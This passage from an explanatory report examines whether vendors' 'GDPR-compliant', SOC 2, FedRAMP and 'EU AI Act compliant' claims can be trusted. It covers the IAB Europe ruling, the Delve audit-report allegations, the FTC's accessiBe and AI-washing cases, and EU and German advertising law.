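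The differences within and between products suggest that vendors and customers share the blame. Dimova and colleagues found a reject button on 55.16% of pages that used Cookiebot. Customers' choices must matter a great deal, because that figure would be near zero or 100% if the product alone decided the outcome. The figure for another popular tool, Cookies Consent, was only 13.39%. Its customers may have cared less about privacy, but default settings and the ease of changing them probably explain part of the gap. A vendor that sells a tool for legal compliance and lets customers switch off a legally required option should at least warn them.

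Other faults are harder to blame on the customer. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) cites earlier research that found some consent tools record a visitor's agreement before the visitor has chosen anything or after they have withdrawn consent. A website owner who had chosen every setting correctly could still break the law and would have no easy way to notice.

### The case against the advertising industry's framework

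Many consent tools follow a common set of rules, the Transparency and Consent Framework. IAB Europe, the trade association for digital advertising, launched it in spring 2018 to help its industry comply with the GDPR. The framework turns a visitor's choices into a short code, which websites pass on to advertising companies.

In February 2022, the Belgian data protection authority ruled that the framework itself broke the GDPR and fined IAB Europe €250,000. It found that IAB Europe had no valid legal basis for processing people's recorded choices, and that the pop-ups explained too little for users to understand what they were agreeing to. It gave IAB Europe two months to present a plan for fixing the framework. IAB Europe appealed, arguing that it only set the rules and was not a controller of anyone's data.

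The Brussels court hearing the appeal referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled on 7 March 2024 that the code is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to a person, for example through an internet address. It also held that IAB Europe is jointly responsible with its members for recording users' choices if it influences that processing for its own purposes, as its binding rules suggested. But that does not automatically make it responsible for what advertising companies do with the data afterwards.

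On 14 May 2025, the Brussels court annulled the Belgian decision for procedural faults, but it largely agreed with the authority on the substance and kept the fine. It confirmed that IAB Europe shared responsibility for recording users' choices, but rejected the finding that the group was also responsible for the advertising auctions that followed.

In the seven years between the framework's launch and the judgment, a website owner could buy a tool that followed the industry's rules exactly and still have a legal problem, because the rules were defective. IAB Europe had written them without official approval, much as AI vendors and private certifiers now write their own criteria for the AI Act.

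### How far does the comparison with the AI Act go?

AI vendors, like GDPR vendors before them, have called products "ready" for a law before it applied, and have used certificates about a company to support claims about its services. In both cases, official certification or standards came later than lawmakers had planned. Buyers have good reason to ask for a test of the product, since the GDPR consent tools failed on points that a website visitor could check in a minute.

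An official GDPR certificate is legally weaker than an AI Act standard. Once the Commission cites a standard, systems that follow it are presumed to conform to the requirements it covers. The GDPR has no such presumption and no CE marking. Under *Article 42 Certification*, a certificate "does not reduce the responsibility" of the company that holds it, and authorities keep all their powers. A lawyer told Computer Weekly's *ICO to support GDPR certification schemes* that a certificate can count in the company's favour when the ICO considers a fine. However, breaching the scheme's rules can itself be a reason for a fine. Vendors therefore lose more from the lack of cited AI Act standards than they did from the lack of GDPR certificates.

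The two laws also divide responsibility differently. The GDPR places the main duties on the controller, so AWS could fairly narrow its claim to saying that customers "can" use its services lawfully. Under the AI Act, the main duties fall mostly on the provider. A vendor of hiring software that says only that employers can use its product in compliance with the Act therefore doesn't say whether it has met its own obligations.

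Timing makes AI claims harder to test as well. The GDPR's duties applied before official certification existed, so an authority could investigate a "GDPR compliant" company from the first day. CNIL, the French data protection authority, penalised Google and Meta ten months before the first European seal existed. By contrast, a vendor's claim to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements could go officially untested until December 2027.

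Vendors in 2018 also had older law to work from. The GDPR kept many principles of the previous data protection rules, and companies had two decades of guidance and decisions on what those principles meant. Vendors of CV-ranking tools have no comparable guidance or decisions on the "appropriate level" of accuracy that the AI Act requires.

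## What happened when cloud providers advertised their security assurance?

Cloud providers have advertised their security for longer than vendors have advertised GDPR compliance. Their customers want evidence that their data is safe, but can rarely inspect the data centres themselves. Over about twenty years, providers have offered them audit reports, public questionnaires and government approvals. Most of these involved an outside party, but that alone did not make them reliable.

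### "SAS 70 certified"

In the 2000s, many hosting and cloud companies called themselves "SAS 70 certified". SAS 70 was an auditing standard that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued in 1992 for a different purpose. If a company paid its staff through an outside payroll firm, the company's auditor needed to know whether the payroll firm's records were reliable. SAS 70 let one auditor examine the payroll firm and write a report that the auditors of all its customers could use.

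SAS 70 dealt with controls that could affect customers' financial statements. It listed no security requirements, and the provider wrote its own control objectives. A data centre could choose objectives about visitor badges and leave out encryption, and the auditor would report only on the chosen objectives. The auditor wrote an opinion, sometimes with reservations, rather than issuing a certificate, and the report was meant mainly for other auditors. The research firm Gartner warned buyers in 2010 that SAS 70 was not proof of security.

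In 2011 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 reports with a family of reports called SOC, now short for System and Organization Controls. SOC 1 reports still supported financial audits, as SAS 70 reports were meant to. SOC 2 reports covered the protection of customers' data, which cloud customers had wanted covered all along.

### What does a SOC 2 report contain?

A SOC 2 report must cover security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company describes its system and lists its controls, which are the measures it uses to meet the AICPA's criteria. An independent accountant then tests the controls and gives an opinion on them.

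There are two types of report. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. Suppose a company has a rule that staff lose access to customer data within a day of leaving. A Type I auditor checks whether the rule and the procedure behind it make sense. A Type II auditor also picks a sample of people who left during the period and checks when the company closed their accounts.

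SOC 2 corrected the main fault of SAS 70 because its criteria concern security and the AICPA sets them. A company still chooses its controls, the systems to include and any categories beyond security, so two companies with clean reports may protect data very differently. Jeff Brown, an adviser quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), said that a Type II report "was never meant to be a security guarantee", but vendors' advertising often suggests that it is one. According to *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, a February 2026 article in the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, some sellers promise "compliance" in weeks or even hours, although SOC 2 examinations never use that term.

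The company being audited also chooses and pays the auditor, and experiments with environmental auditors in India suggest that this arrangement can change what auditors report. Dozens of software firms, which also have an interest in the result, sell tools that automatically collect evidence from a client's systems and can save a lot of tedious work. Most of these firms are not accountants and cannot sign a report, so some have built networks of audit firms, often small ones, and refer clients to them. An auditor that depends on these referrals has a reason to be quick and agreeable.

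Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the magazine that any five reports from some high-volume firms are "all exactly the same", apart from the client's logo. Schellman competes with those firms and probably charges more, so O'Brien is not neutral. But the concern was not new. Maner CPA's *Completing Peer Review Engagement Profiles* refers to a December 2022 alert on the risks of SOC 2 work, including that auditors may rely on information from these tools without testing it properly.

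### Self-assessment in the STAR registry

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, launched a free public registry called STAR in 2011. At the first level, a cloud provider assesses its own security by answering a standard questionnaire and publishing the answers. The second level requires an outside audit.

The advantage of a first-level entry over a SOC 2 report is that anyone can read it, while companies normally show SOC 2 reports only to selected customers. Readers can compare the entry with a competitor's answers to the same questions and quote it to the provider after a breach. But a provider that says it is "in the STAR registry" may mean either level, and a buyer has to look up the entry to find out which.

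### "FedRAMP compliant" and "FedRAMP authorised"

The US government set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 for cloud services that hold federal data, and it does not accept a questionnaire instead. On the traditional route, the provider implements a fixed set of controls from NIST, with more controls for more sensitive data. An accredited assessor tests the controls, and a federal agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and authorise the service. The provider must keep reporting on its security afterwards.

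Under FedRAMP, too, the provider usually pays the assessor, but it can't choose its own controls, and an agency that will bear the consequences makes the final decision. The process has been slow and expensive. In 2025, FedRAMP began testing a faster route that relies more on automated evidence.

"FedRAMP compliant" is a vendor's own description, while "authorised" has meant that the government approved a particular service. The two are easy to confuse. A small software company may run its product on a large provider's authorised cloud and call the product compliant. That authorisation covers the data centre and the basic services, but not the small company's code or how it manages passwords. FedRAMP's public marketplace lists services by name, so a buyer can check whether a product is authorised in a few minutes.

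The Defense Department found a similar problem with the word "equivalent". Its contractors could use a cloud service without an authorisation if the service met equivalent requirements, but for years it was unclear who had to verify that. In December 2023, a department memo required an accredited assessor to confirm that the service met every control in FedRAMP's moderate set.

Misstating a service's FedRAMP status can lead to criminal charges. In December 2025, federal prosecutors charged a former senior manager at a government contractor with wire fraud, major government fraud and obstruction of a federal audit. The indictment alleges the manager told agencies a cloud platform had the controls required for FedRAMP's high level while knowing it did not. It also alleges the manager told colleagues to hide faults from the outside assessors during tests and demonstrations. An indictment is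 not proof, but the alleged method shows how a company could deceive even a competent assessor if it controls what the assessor sees.

### Why the Pentagon stopped relying on contractors' word

Defence contractors also keep sensitive government information on their own networks. From the end of 2017, Defense Department contracts obliged them to meet 110 security requirements from NIST. In practice, accepting a contract counted as declaring that they met the requirements, and the department did not usually check.

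In July 2019, the department's inspector general published an audit that found contractors did not consistently apply the controls required to protect this information. Some had not set up multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, and some did not enforce strong passwords. These requirements are among the easiest to understand, so vague rules can't explain the failures. The audit also found that contracting offices had no process for verifying contractors' security before awarding contracts.

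The department first asked for a more precise self-declaration. From November 2020, contractors had to score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and submit the result. Meanwhile it was designing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which now has three levels:

| Level | Information at stake | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | The contractor, every year |
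| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | The contractor or an accredited outside assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | The most sensitive unclassified information | Government assessors, every three years |

At every level, a senior official at the contractor must also affirm each year that the company still complies. The outside assessors may not certify a company they have advised on its preparations.

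The department published the first version of CMMC in January 2020, simplified it in 2021 and began putting it into contracts on 10 November 2025, at first mostly with self-assessments. Under the rule, the second phase starts on 10 November 2026, when contracts that involve sensitive information generally require an outside assessment. The department may postpone that requirement to a later option period of a contract. Full implementation is due in November 2028, nine years after the audit.

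The AI Act's internal control resembles the arrangement the Pentagon is moving away from, in which the seller signs a declaration and faces little checking before the sale. The Pentagon wrote the contracts and had a detailed list of requirements from the start, advantages that AI regulators lack. Self-declaration still failed often enough that the Pentagon is dropping it for much of its sensitive work.

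### The unfinished EU cloud scheme

The EU has tried to create a single cloud certificate to replace a patchwork of national ones. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a draft in December 2020 with three levels of assurance. Later drafts would have required providers at the highest level to be immune from foreign laws, which would in effect have excluded the large American companies. This requirement was a bigger obstacle than the technical controls. France supported it, while other member states and much of the industry opposed it. A draft from March 2024 dropped the requirement, but the argument continued.

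The scheme was still a draft when the Commission proposed revising the underlying Cybersecurity Act in January 2026. No provider can hold the EU cloud certificate until the EU adopts the scheme, and providers that claim to be "ready" for it are referring to a text that has changed on a central point at least twice.

### What did Delve sell?

The weaknesses of SOC 2 all appeared in the accusations against Delve, an American start-up that sold compliance software. Two MIT dropouts, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, founded it in 2023. Customers bought help with SOC 2 reports, ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for information security, and compliance with the GDPR and HIPAA, the US law on health data. Delve advertised that its AI agents would gather the evidence and cut months of work to days.

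Investors valued the company at $300 million in July 2025. In January 2026, Kocalar said it had more than 1,000 customers, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Several were well-known AI companies.

In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve of faking compliance (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The author said they worked for a former customer and had investigated with people from other customers. Delve first quoted the author's employer $15,000 for SOC 2, then lowered the price to $6,000 and included ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. According to the post, Delve's software provided ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place and a risk assessment with ten default risks. It also let the customer publish a web page listing its security measures before the customer had done any work.

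The author admits that their employer adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet when the software gave customers false answers. The admission is embarrassing, which makes the account more believable, but it also gives the author a motive to shift the blame to Delve.

### How DeepDelver compared the 494 reports

The more important evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to customers' audit reports. DeepDelver counted 575 text files: 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 forms for ISO/IEC 27001. DeepDelver found a stock sentence about endpoint security software in 493 of the SOC 2 reports and an ungrammatical sentence about security policies in 492.

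Some later accounts misread this figure. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, wrote that 493 of the 494 reports "were nearly identical". The search counted the reports that contained a given sentence, and two reports can share a sentence while differing in everything else. Both sentences it searched for also come from the system description, the client's part of the report. Shared wording there suggests a common template, which can be honest if the client corrects it.

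A second comparison, of the auditor's test results in the 259 Type II reports, is harder to explain innocently. In all 259, the auditor concluded that the same four controls could not be tested because the relevant event had not happened. That would mean none of the companies had suffered a security incident, made a significant change to its key staff or lost a customer. In every report, one of these conclusions was missing the same word: "because there no security incidents reported during the engagement".

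This would be very unlikely if the auditors had really looked, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each company had only a 5% chance of losing a customer during the period, which DeepDelver puts at three months. If the companies were independent, the chance that none of the 259 lost one would be 0.95^259, or less than one in 500,000. Either someone copied the conclusions, or they were placeholders for an auditor to replace later.

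The placeholder explanation matters because the leaked files were drafts. DeepDelver answers that some drafts already contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its company, and that the final reports matched the drafts. DeepDelver compares draft and final versions for a few companies and reports no difference in the text except the auditor's digital signature. DeepDelver asserts the same of the others but shows no systematic comparison, so this step is weaker than the two text searches.

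The spreadsheet was called "Ongoing Accorp audits", after one audit firm, so the sample may also not represent customers who used other auditors. Some entries were tests filled with random letters, and at least one company appeared more than once, so the 494 reports probably cover fewer than 494 customers.

### Delve's denial and what happened next

Delve confirmed the leak but denied committing fraud. Around the end of December 2025, shortly after the leak, Kaushik had emailed customers to say that human error had exposed a document with links to draft audit reports. He called the accusations false and assured them that their reports were valid. According to IANS, Delve said after the March post that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that its supposedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates. Delve also said that customers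 can choose their own auditors.

In a video on 3 April 2026, quoted in The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the founders described the posts as "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor" and part of a smear campaign. Kaushik said the posts relied on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. None of these statements explains why the same word was missing from 259 auditor's conclusions.

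By then Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, had removed the company from its directory. Kocalar described this as "parting ways". Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Y Combinator did not publish findings about the audit reports.

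The accusations also reached a federal court in Texas. On 27 March, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used software library for AI applications. The AI recruiting company Mercor was among those affected. LiteLLM's developer had displayed a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate obtained through Delve. ComplianceHub.Wiki, an unsigned website that cites the docket, reports that two plaintiffs named Delve as a defendant alongside Mercor and the developer in an amended class action complaint of 5 April.

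The complaint alleges at least 494 fabricated reports, the same number as in DeepDelver's post, so it seems to repeat that evidence and does little to confirm it. The plaintiffs also treat LiteLLM's decision to leave Delve and seek new certificates as an implicit admission, but a company might do that simply to protect its reputation. Even a genuine audit might not have stopped the attack.

On 21 May, Chio, who runs a company that assesses vendors' risks, noted that the allegations remained unproven. No public ruling since then appears to have settled them.

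In May 2026, before any ruling, the AICPA issued guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who periodically inspect other firms' work. It does not accuse Delve. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards. Under the guidance, reading a single file is often not enough, and a reviewer who sees signs of trouble, such as unrealistic deadlines, may compare several reports, often about five, from different partners in the firm.

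From 1 June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of reviews at firms that do SOC 2 work. A separate revision of the standards would strengthen the rules on evidence and risk assessment. The AICPA had proposed it in February, before the Delve post, and had not finished it by 22 August, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026).

### What does an outside check need besides an outsider?

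An outside assessor needs criteria that the client cannot rewrite. SAS 70 audits showed little about security, even though outside auditors did them, because providers chose what the auditors would examine. A private AI certificate has the same weakness if the vendor decides which model and risks it covers. Notified bodies under the AI Act will at least work from legal requirements, even if those are broadly worded.

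The assessor also has to gather some of the evidence. If the client, or a software company that the client pays, supplies all of it, the assessor can check only whether that evidence is consistent. For a hiring tool, the assessor has to run the model on data the vendor has not seen. The FedRAMP indictment suggests also testing the system without the client's staff operating it.

Somebody then has to check the assessors, and the Delve case shows why individual customers can't. Each customer saw only one report, which might have looked thorough. The repeated conclusions became obvious only when someone compared hundreds of reports, which was possible only because the confidential SOC 2 reports had leaked. A supervisor with a right to see the reports could have found the repetition with a text search in an afternoon. The authorities that oversee notified bodies could do this with AI Act certificates,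 as could a private certifier's accreditation body.

Better audits will not help much if buyers only want the document. DeepDelver recalls that quite a few large customers never opened the SOC 2 report and just ticked a box. Others found the problem without a leak or an investigation, by asking for the penetration test and the risk assessment behind it. DeepDelver's employer lost several deals because it could not answer their questions.

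## When does a compliance claim break the law?

A compliance claim can be illegal well before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, because advertising law already covers it. Under American and European rules, an advertisement's legality depends partly on what it leads customers to believe, and advertisers are expected to have evidence for factual statements.

### The American test

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. Under a policy statement that it still uses (FTC, 1983), an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably, on a point likely to affect what they buy. The FTC doesn't have to show that the advertisement actually deceived anyone.

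If an advertisement targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A bank's lawyers may know that the high-risk duties start in December 2027, but the owner of a small shop probably does not. If reasonable customers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. "EU AI Act compliant" has this problem because a vendor may mean only that it is breaking no current rule, while small employers reasonably take the phrase to mean that the product already meets the high-risk requirements.

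A misleading headline may break the law even if the text below it is accurate, because customers may read only the headline. For example, the careful explanation below the bold slogan on SHL's page may not protect the company if the slogan misleads. A standard disclaimer may not protect a vendor either.

The FTC generally doesn't challenge obvious exaggeration or honest opinion. In 1963 it wrote that nobody could reasonably object to "Danish pastry" made in America. It later refused to excuse calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle," because the rest of the advertisement encouraged buyers to take the phrase seriously. "Compliant" is more specific than either phrase. A vendor could instead write, "In our opinion, based on our own tests, this tool meets Article 15." That is acceptable if the vendor believes it and has run the tests.

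Under a second policy statement, from the FTC (1984), a company must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it, because such a claim implies that the company has grounds for it. The amount of evidence required depends on factors including the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable. If an advertisement refers to tests, the company must have those tests as evidence.

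A vendor that advertises in January and first tests its product in March has broken the law even if the results are good. The FTC may consider the later results when deciding whether to bring a case or how strict an order to write. Approval by an industry's self-regulatory body does not automatically protect the advertiser, and a private AI badge is unlikely to offer more protection.

### accessiBe's promise of automatic compliance

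The closest American precedent for a claim of compliance with the AI Act is a case about website accessibility for people with disabilities. Since 2019, accessiBe has sold accessWidget, a plug-in that it said used AI to make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). An international web consortium publishes WCAG, and accessibility laws in many countries rely on it.

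The FTC's *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc., Complaint* quotes advertising in which accessiBe called its product the "#1 fully automated ADA and WCAG compliance solution" (ADA is the Americans with Disabilities Act). Customers added one line of code to their website. According to accessiBe, a menu for adjusting fonts and colours then covered 30% of the WCAG requirements immediately, and the AI handled the other 70% within 48 hours. The company said the software would rescan the site every 24 hours, "always ensuring compliance". The standard plan cost $490 a year.

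WCAG consists of criteria that a tester can check one by one. For example, a visitor must be able to operate everything on a page with a keyboard, and images need a text description that screen-reading software can speak aloud. The criteria have three levels, and the usual target is the middle one, AA. A website reaches AA only by meeting every relevant criterion at the lowest and middle levels, so a single failure disproves a claim of compliance.

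The FTC relied on manual tests of websites that used accessWidget, and alleged many failures:

- On one site, the description of a meat dish was "Brown bread on white ceramic plate".
- Screen-reading software announced a five-star rating as a "previous" button.
- Keyboard users got stuck in a search box, or could not move to another month in a booking form.
- Some videos and recordings had no adequate captions or transcripts.

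accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the websites they checked. The company therefore had evidence against its claim in its own files. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had paid for articles that looked like independent reviews, including $1,900 for one on a web design site, and had sometimes asked publishers to leave out the word "sponsored".

Although accessiBe had promised compliance with both the ADA and WCAG, the FTC's charge about the performance of its product, accessWidget, concerned only WCAG. The FTC therefore did not have to prove what the ADA requires of a website. WCAG's scope was still open to some argument. Many websites send visitors to another company's pages to pay or book, and accessWidget did not fix those pages. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, took no position on whether the ADA or WCAG covers them. Ferguson,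 who now chairs the FTC, supported the charge because the failures on the websites' own pages were enough to prove deception.

### What may accessiBe still advertise?

The FTC finalized its settlement with accessiBe on 21 April 2025. The company agreed to pay $1 million, which the FTC said it might use for refunds, and neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

The FTC's *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc., Decision and Order* allows the company to claim that its product makes any website WCAG-compliant only if the claim is true and the company has reliable evidence when it makes it. Qualified people must have carried out the tests objectively, using methods that their profession accepts. accessiBe must also weigh the favourable results against all the other relevant evidence, so it cannot rely only on websites where the product worked.

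The order requires accessiBe to tell customers, before they pay, that its product does not fix pages on other companies' domains. The company must keep the evidence for each claim, and any tests or complaints that contradict it, for five years after it last makes the claim. The order lasts at least 20 years, and the maximum penalty in January 2025 was $51,744 per violation.

Vendors that advertise compliance with the AI Act could adopt the same rules voluntarily. A vendor of hiring software could keep a file for each advertised claim, including the bias tests its software failed as well as those it passed. The file would show what the company knew when it published the claim.

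### Seals that nobody had awarded

Some compliance claims are mainly about who has checked the company, and these can be easier to disprove. One example involves HIPAA, the US health data law. GoodRx, which offers drug discounts and online medical appointments, displayed a "HIPAA Secure" seal on the homepage of its telehealth service. The FTC alleged in 2023 that the seal falsely suggested that GoodRx complied with HIPAA. GoodRx paid $1.5 million, but the payment was for breaking a separate rule on notifying people about breaches of their health data, according to The Markup's *The FTC Is Taking On Telehealth's Data Sharing Problem, Starting with GoodRx* (2023).

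BetterHelp, an online therapy service, displayed a HIPAA seal from September 2013 to December 2020, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Its customer service staff told people they could see "our HIPAA certification" at the bottom of its web pages. But the FTC's *Analysis to Aid Public Comment* notes that no government agency or other outsider had reviewed BetterHelp's practices for HIPAA compliance. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, but the payment was not for the seal alone, because the case also covered its sharing of users' health data with advertising platforms.

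Choate's *FTC Orders BetterHelp to Pay $7.8M in AdTech Ruling* adds that no certifier or agency has authority to assess HIPAA compliance. An "EU AI Act certificate" for hiring software has the same weakness. A vendor could present such a certificate as private, but would take a serious risk by implying that it was official.

The FTC does not enforce HIPAA, but it holds companies accountable for falsely claiming HIPAA certification. It has also acted against American companies that falsely claimed to take part in the former Privacy Shield programme. It could treat a false claim about the AI Act the same way if the advertisement affected American customers.

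In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a related case against Global Predictions, an investment adviser that had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found the claim false, and the company paid $175,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Global Predictions was registered with the SEC, as many investment advisers must be, but registration does not mean the SEC has approved an adviser's AI. A vendor of hiring software that calls its product "regulated under the EU AI Act" could create a similar impression of official approval.

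Compliance claims can also mislead investors. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026), a review for the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the SEC's 2024 cases were followed by class actions in which shareholders accuse listed companies of exaggerating their AI. A publicly traded vendor therefore has to be as careful in a stock market filing as on a product page.

### How active is the FTC now?

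The FTC launched Operation AI Comply, a campaign against deceptive AI claims, in September 2024. The change of administration in 2025 raised doubts about whether it would continue. Later events do not support the conclusion in Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* that the FTC had largely stopped bringing cases about what AI products can do.

In May 2026, the FTC accused Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms of selling an AI service that did not exist. The firms had told small businesses that "Active Listening" would pick up conversations through smart devices and use them to target advertisements. According to the FTC, they collected no voice data and instead resold email lists at a large markup. The FTC (2026) finalised the settlements, totalling $930,000, on 27 August.

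DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts the case it covers as the FTC's thirteenth since 2024 about exaggerated AI claims. Seven of the last eight involved claims made to businesses. Vendors of hiring software also sell to businesses, so they can't assume that the FTC protects only individuals.

Several of these cases were about missing or unsuitable evidence. Everything PR's *What Is Operation AI Comply?* (2026) describes Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was 53% accurate on general text, because the underlying model had been tuned for academic writing. A hiring vendor would run the same risk if it tested its tool on applicants for office jobs and advertised the result for nurses and drivers.

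Companies that supply misleading material for others to use can also be liable. In the Cox case, the FTC brought an extra charge against the two smaller firms because they gave Cox the marketing material that misled its customers. By the same reasoning, a company that sells AI vendors a misleading compliance badge for their websites could be liable along with the vendors.

In December 2025, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, and criticised the original charge as too broad. Selling software that drafts declarations of conformity is therefore probably not deceptive merely because a dishonest customer could use it to draft a false one.

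The FTC's chairman, Ferguson, presents these cases as good for the industry. He told a Senate committee in April 2026 that the agency encourages growth in AI by "targeting bad actors who undermine innovation through deception". So the agency's support for AI companies does not seem to extend to false advertising, though thirteen cases in about two years is few for such a large market.

### EU rules for consumers and for business customers

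EU law protects consumers more strictly than it protects businesses. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 blacklists practices that are always unfair when a trader deals with consumers, so an authority does not have to show that they influenced anyone's decision. Two entries on the list apply directly to compliance badges. A trader may not display a trust mark or quality mark without the necessary authorisation, or falsely claim that a public or private body has approved its product.

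A company that sells parents a tutoring app with a logo reading "Approved under the EU AI Act" breaks the second rule if no body has approved the app. A vendor that buys a badge from a private certifier doesn't break the first rule, because it has the certifier's permission to display the badge, even if the certifier checked very little. To act against that vendor, an authority would have to rely on the directive's general ban on misleading practices and show that the badge was likely to deceive the average consumer and affect a decision.

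The EU has since added another entry to the blacklist, which member states had to apply from 27 September 2026. It bans traders from presenting something the law requires of every product in a category as a special feature of their own. An app maker could now break this rule by advertising to consumers, as a unique advantage, that people always know its chatbot is AI. The statement might be true, but the AI Act already requires this of chatbot providers. From December 2027, the same could apply to boasts about meeting the high-risk requirements.

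Most compliance claims for hiring software are aimed at employers, whom the blacklist doesn't protect. Employers have to rely on the Misleading and Comparative Advertising Directive of 2006, which bans advertising that is likely to deceive the people it reaches and affect their economic behaviour, or to harm a competitor. A court can stop such advertising without proof of actual loss or bad intent. It can also ask the advertiser for evidence where appropriate, and treat a factual claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or too weak. The directive sets only a minimum, so a business customer may have more protection in one member state than in another.

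The rules on CE marking apply whoever the customer is. They ban misuse of the mark and other signs that are likely to mislead people about its meaning or form. A badge that imitates the letters "CE" and adds "AI Act" could break this ban. Member states must provide penalties for misuse.

Under the AI Act, a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from an authority or notified body faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. The fine has been available since August 2025, but it does not cover statements to the public.

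| Rule | Whom it protects | Does it reach an advertisement from December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on deceptive practices | Consumers and business customers | Yes |
| EU consumer rules, including the blacklist | Consumers | Yes |
| EU misleading advertising rules | Business customers and competitors | Yes |
| CE marking rules | Anyone who may rely on the mark | Yes, if it shows the mark or an imitation |
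| AI Act fine for false information | Authorities and notified bodies | No, unless the vendor repeats the claim in reply to a request |

For high-risk systems, even that last possibility is limited for now, because the provider's duty to prove conformity to an authority on request is among the postponed rules. But an authority can already ask about the Act's bans. A vendor that falsely replies that its video-interview software does not read applicants' emotions could be fined today.

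### How a competitor can sue

In Germany, competitors do much of the policing of advertising. Ottofuelling's *Automotive Fallrechtspraxis unter wettbewerbsrechtlichen Aspekten* (2025) explains that they can demand that a company stop an unlawful practice, remove its effects and pay damages. Certain associations can also take action. One of these is Wettbewerbszentrale, which is supported by businesses. Its *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) reports that it handled 3,137 legal matters in 2025 and that misleading claims made up 57% of its enforcement work.

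The Higher Regional Court in Koblenz ruled on such a dispute on 8 July 2025. According to heise online's *Higher Regional Court*, a company had advertised its software for managing training courses as "the simplest and most efficient". A competitor sent a warning letter demanding that the company stop making the claim and promise to pay €10,000 if it repeated it. The company refused, and the competitor asked for a temporary injunction.

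The lower court in Mainz thought the advertising unlawful but dismissed the application as a possible abuse, partly because it considered the €10,000 penalty too high. The Koblenz court disagreed. It found the penalty acceptable and pointed out that competitors have no general duty to monitor the market, so the case did not fail just because the advertisement had been online for some time.

The court also rejected the argument that "simplest" and "most efficient" were matters of taste. A company could show efficiency through time saved, for example, and simplicity through the number of clicks a task takes. The advertiser had offered no evidence of either, so the court treated its claims as misleading.

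A competitor could challenge "EU AI Act compliant" or "DSGVO-konform" (German for "GDPR-compliant") in a similar way. It would send a warning letter asking what the claim rests on, and go to court if the answer was poor. But the Koblenz case concerned superlatives, which German courts treat strictly. For an ordinary statement such as "compliant", a court may expect the competitor to do more to show that the claim is wrong. The competitor could start with faults it can see for itself, such as a product manual that doesn't describe any logs.

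A competitor's lawsuit can be much faster than waiting for a regulator. The Koblenz dispute had gone through two courts by early July of the year it began, while the FTC told accessiBe about its investigation in November 2022 and finalised the order in April 2025. But a competitor has commercial motives, and may sue over a harmless phrase or ignore a serious fault that its own product shares.

### Can a claim be false before the standard exists?

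None of these cases concerned the AI Act. In accessiBe's case, the FTC could compare websites with published criteria, such as whether a visitor could operate a booking form with a keyboard. No such criteria exist yet for the "appropriate level" of accuracy that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

Suppose a vendor claims that its CV-ranking tool meets Article 15. Its staff have compared the tool's shortlists with those of experienced recruiters, found that they agree on 70% of applicants and decided that this is good enough. An authority might prefer 85%, but that would not make the claim false. The authority would have to show that no careful expert would accept 70%, or that the advertisement hid something important. If the vendor had published the figure and its method, it would probably win.

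A vendor that had run no tests would be in a much weaker position. The FTC would not have to establish the right level of accuracy, because the vendor would have no reasonable basis for claiming any level. A European court could reach a similar result by asking the vendor for evidence. The Koblenz court did not excuse an advertiser that had no evidence, even though there was no official standard of simplicity either.

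Experts do not yet agree on how much testing the AI Act requires, so authorities will find it harder to reject weak evidence than to notice missing evidence. They can still reject irrelevant evidence, such as SafeHire AI's promise about where data is stored, which has no bearing on the quality of its training data.

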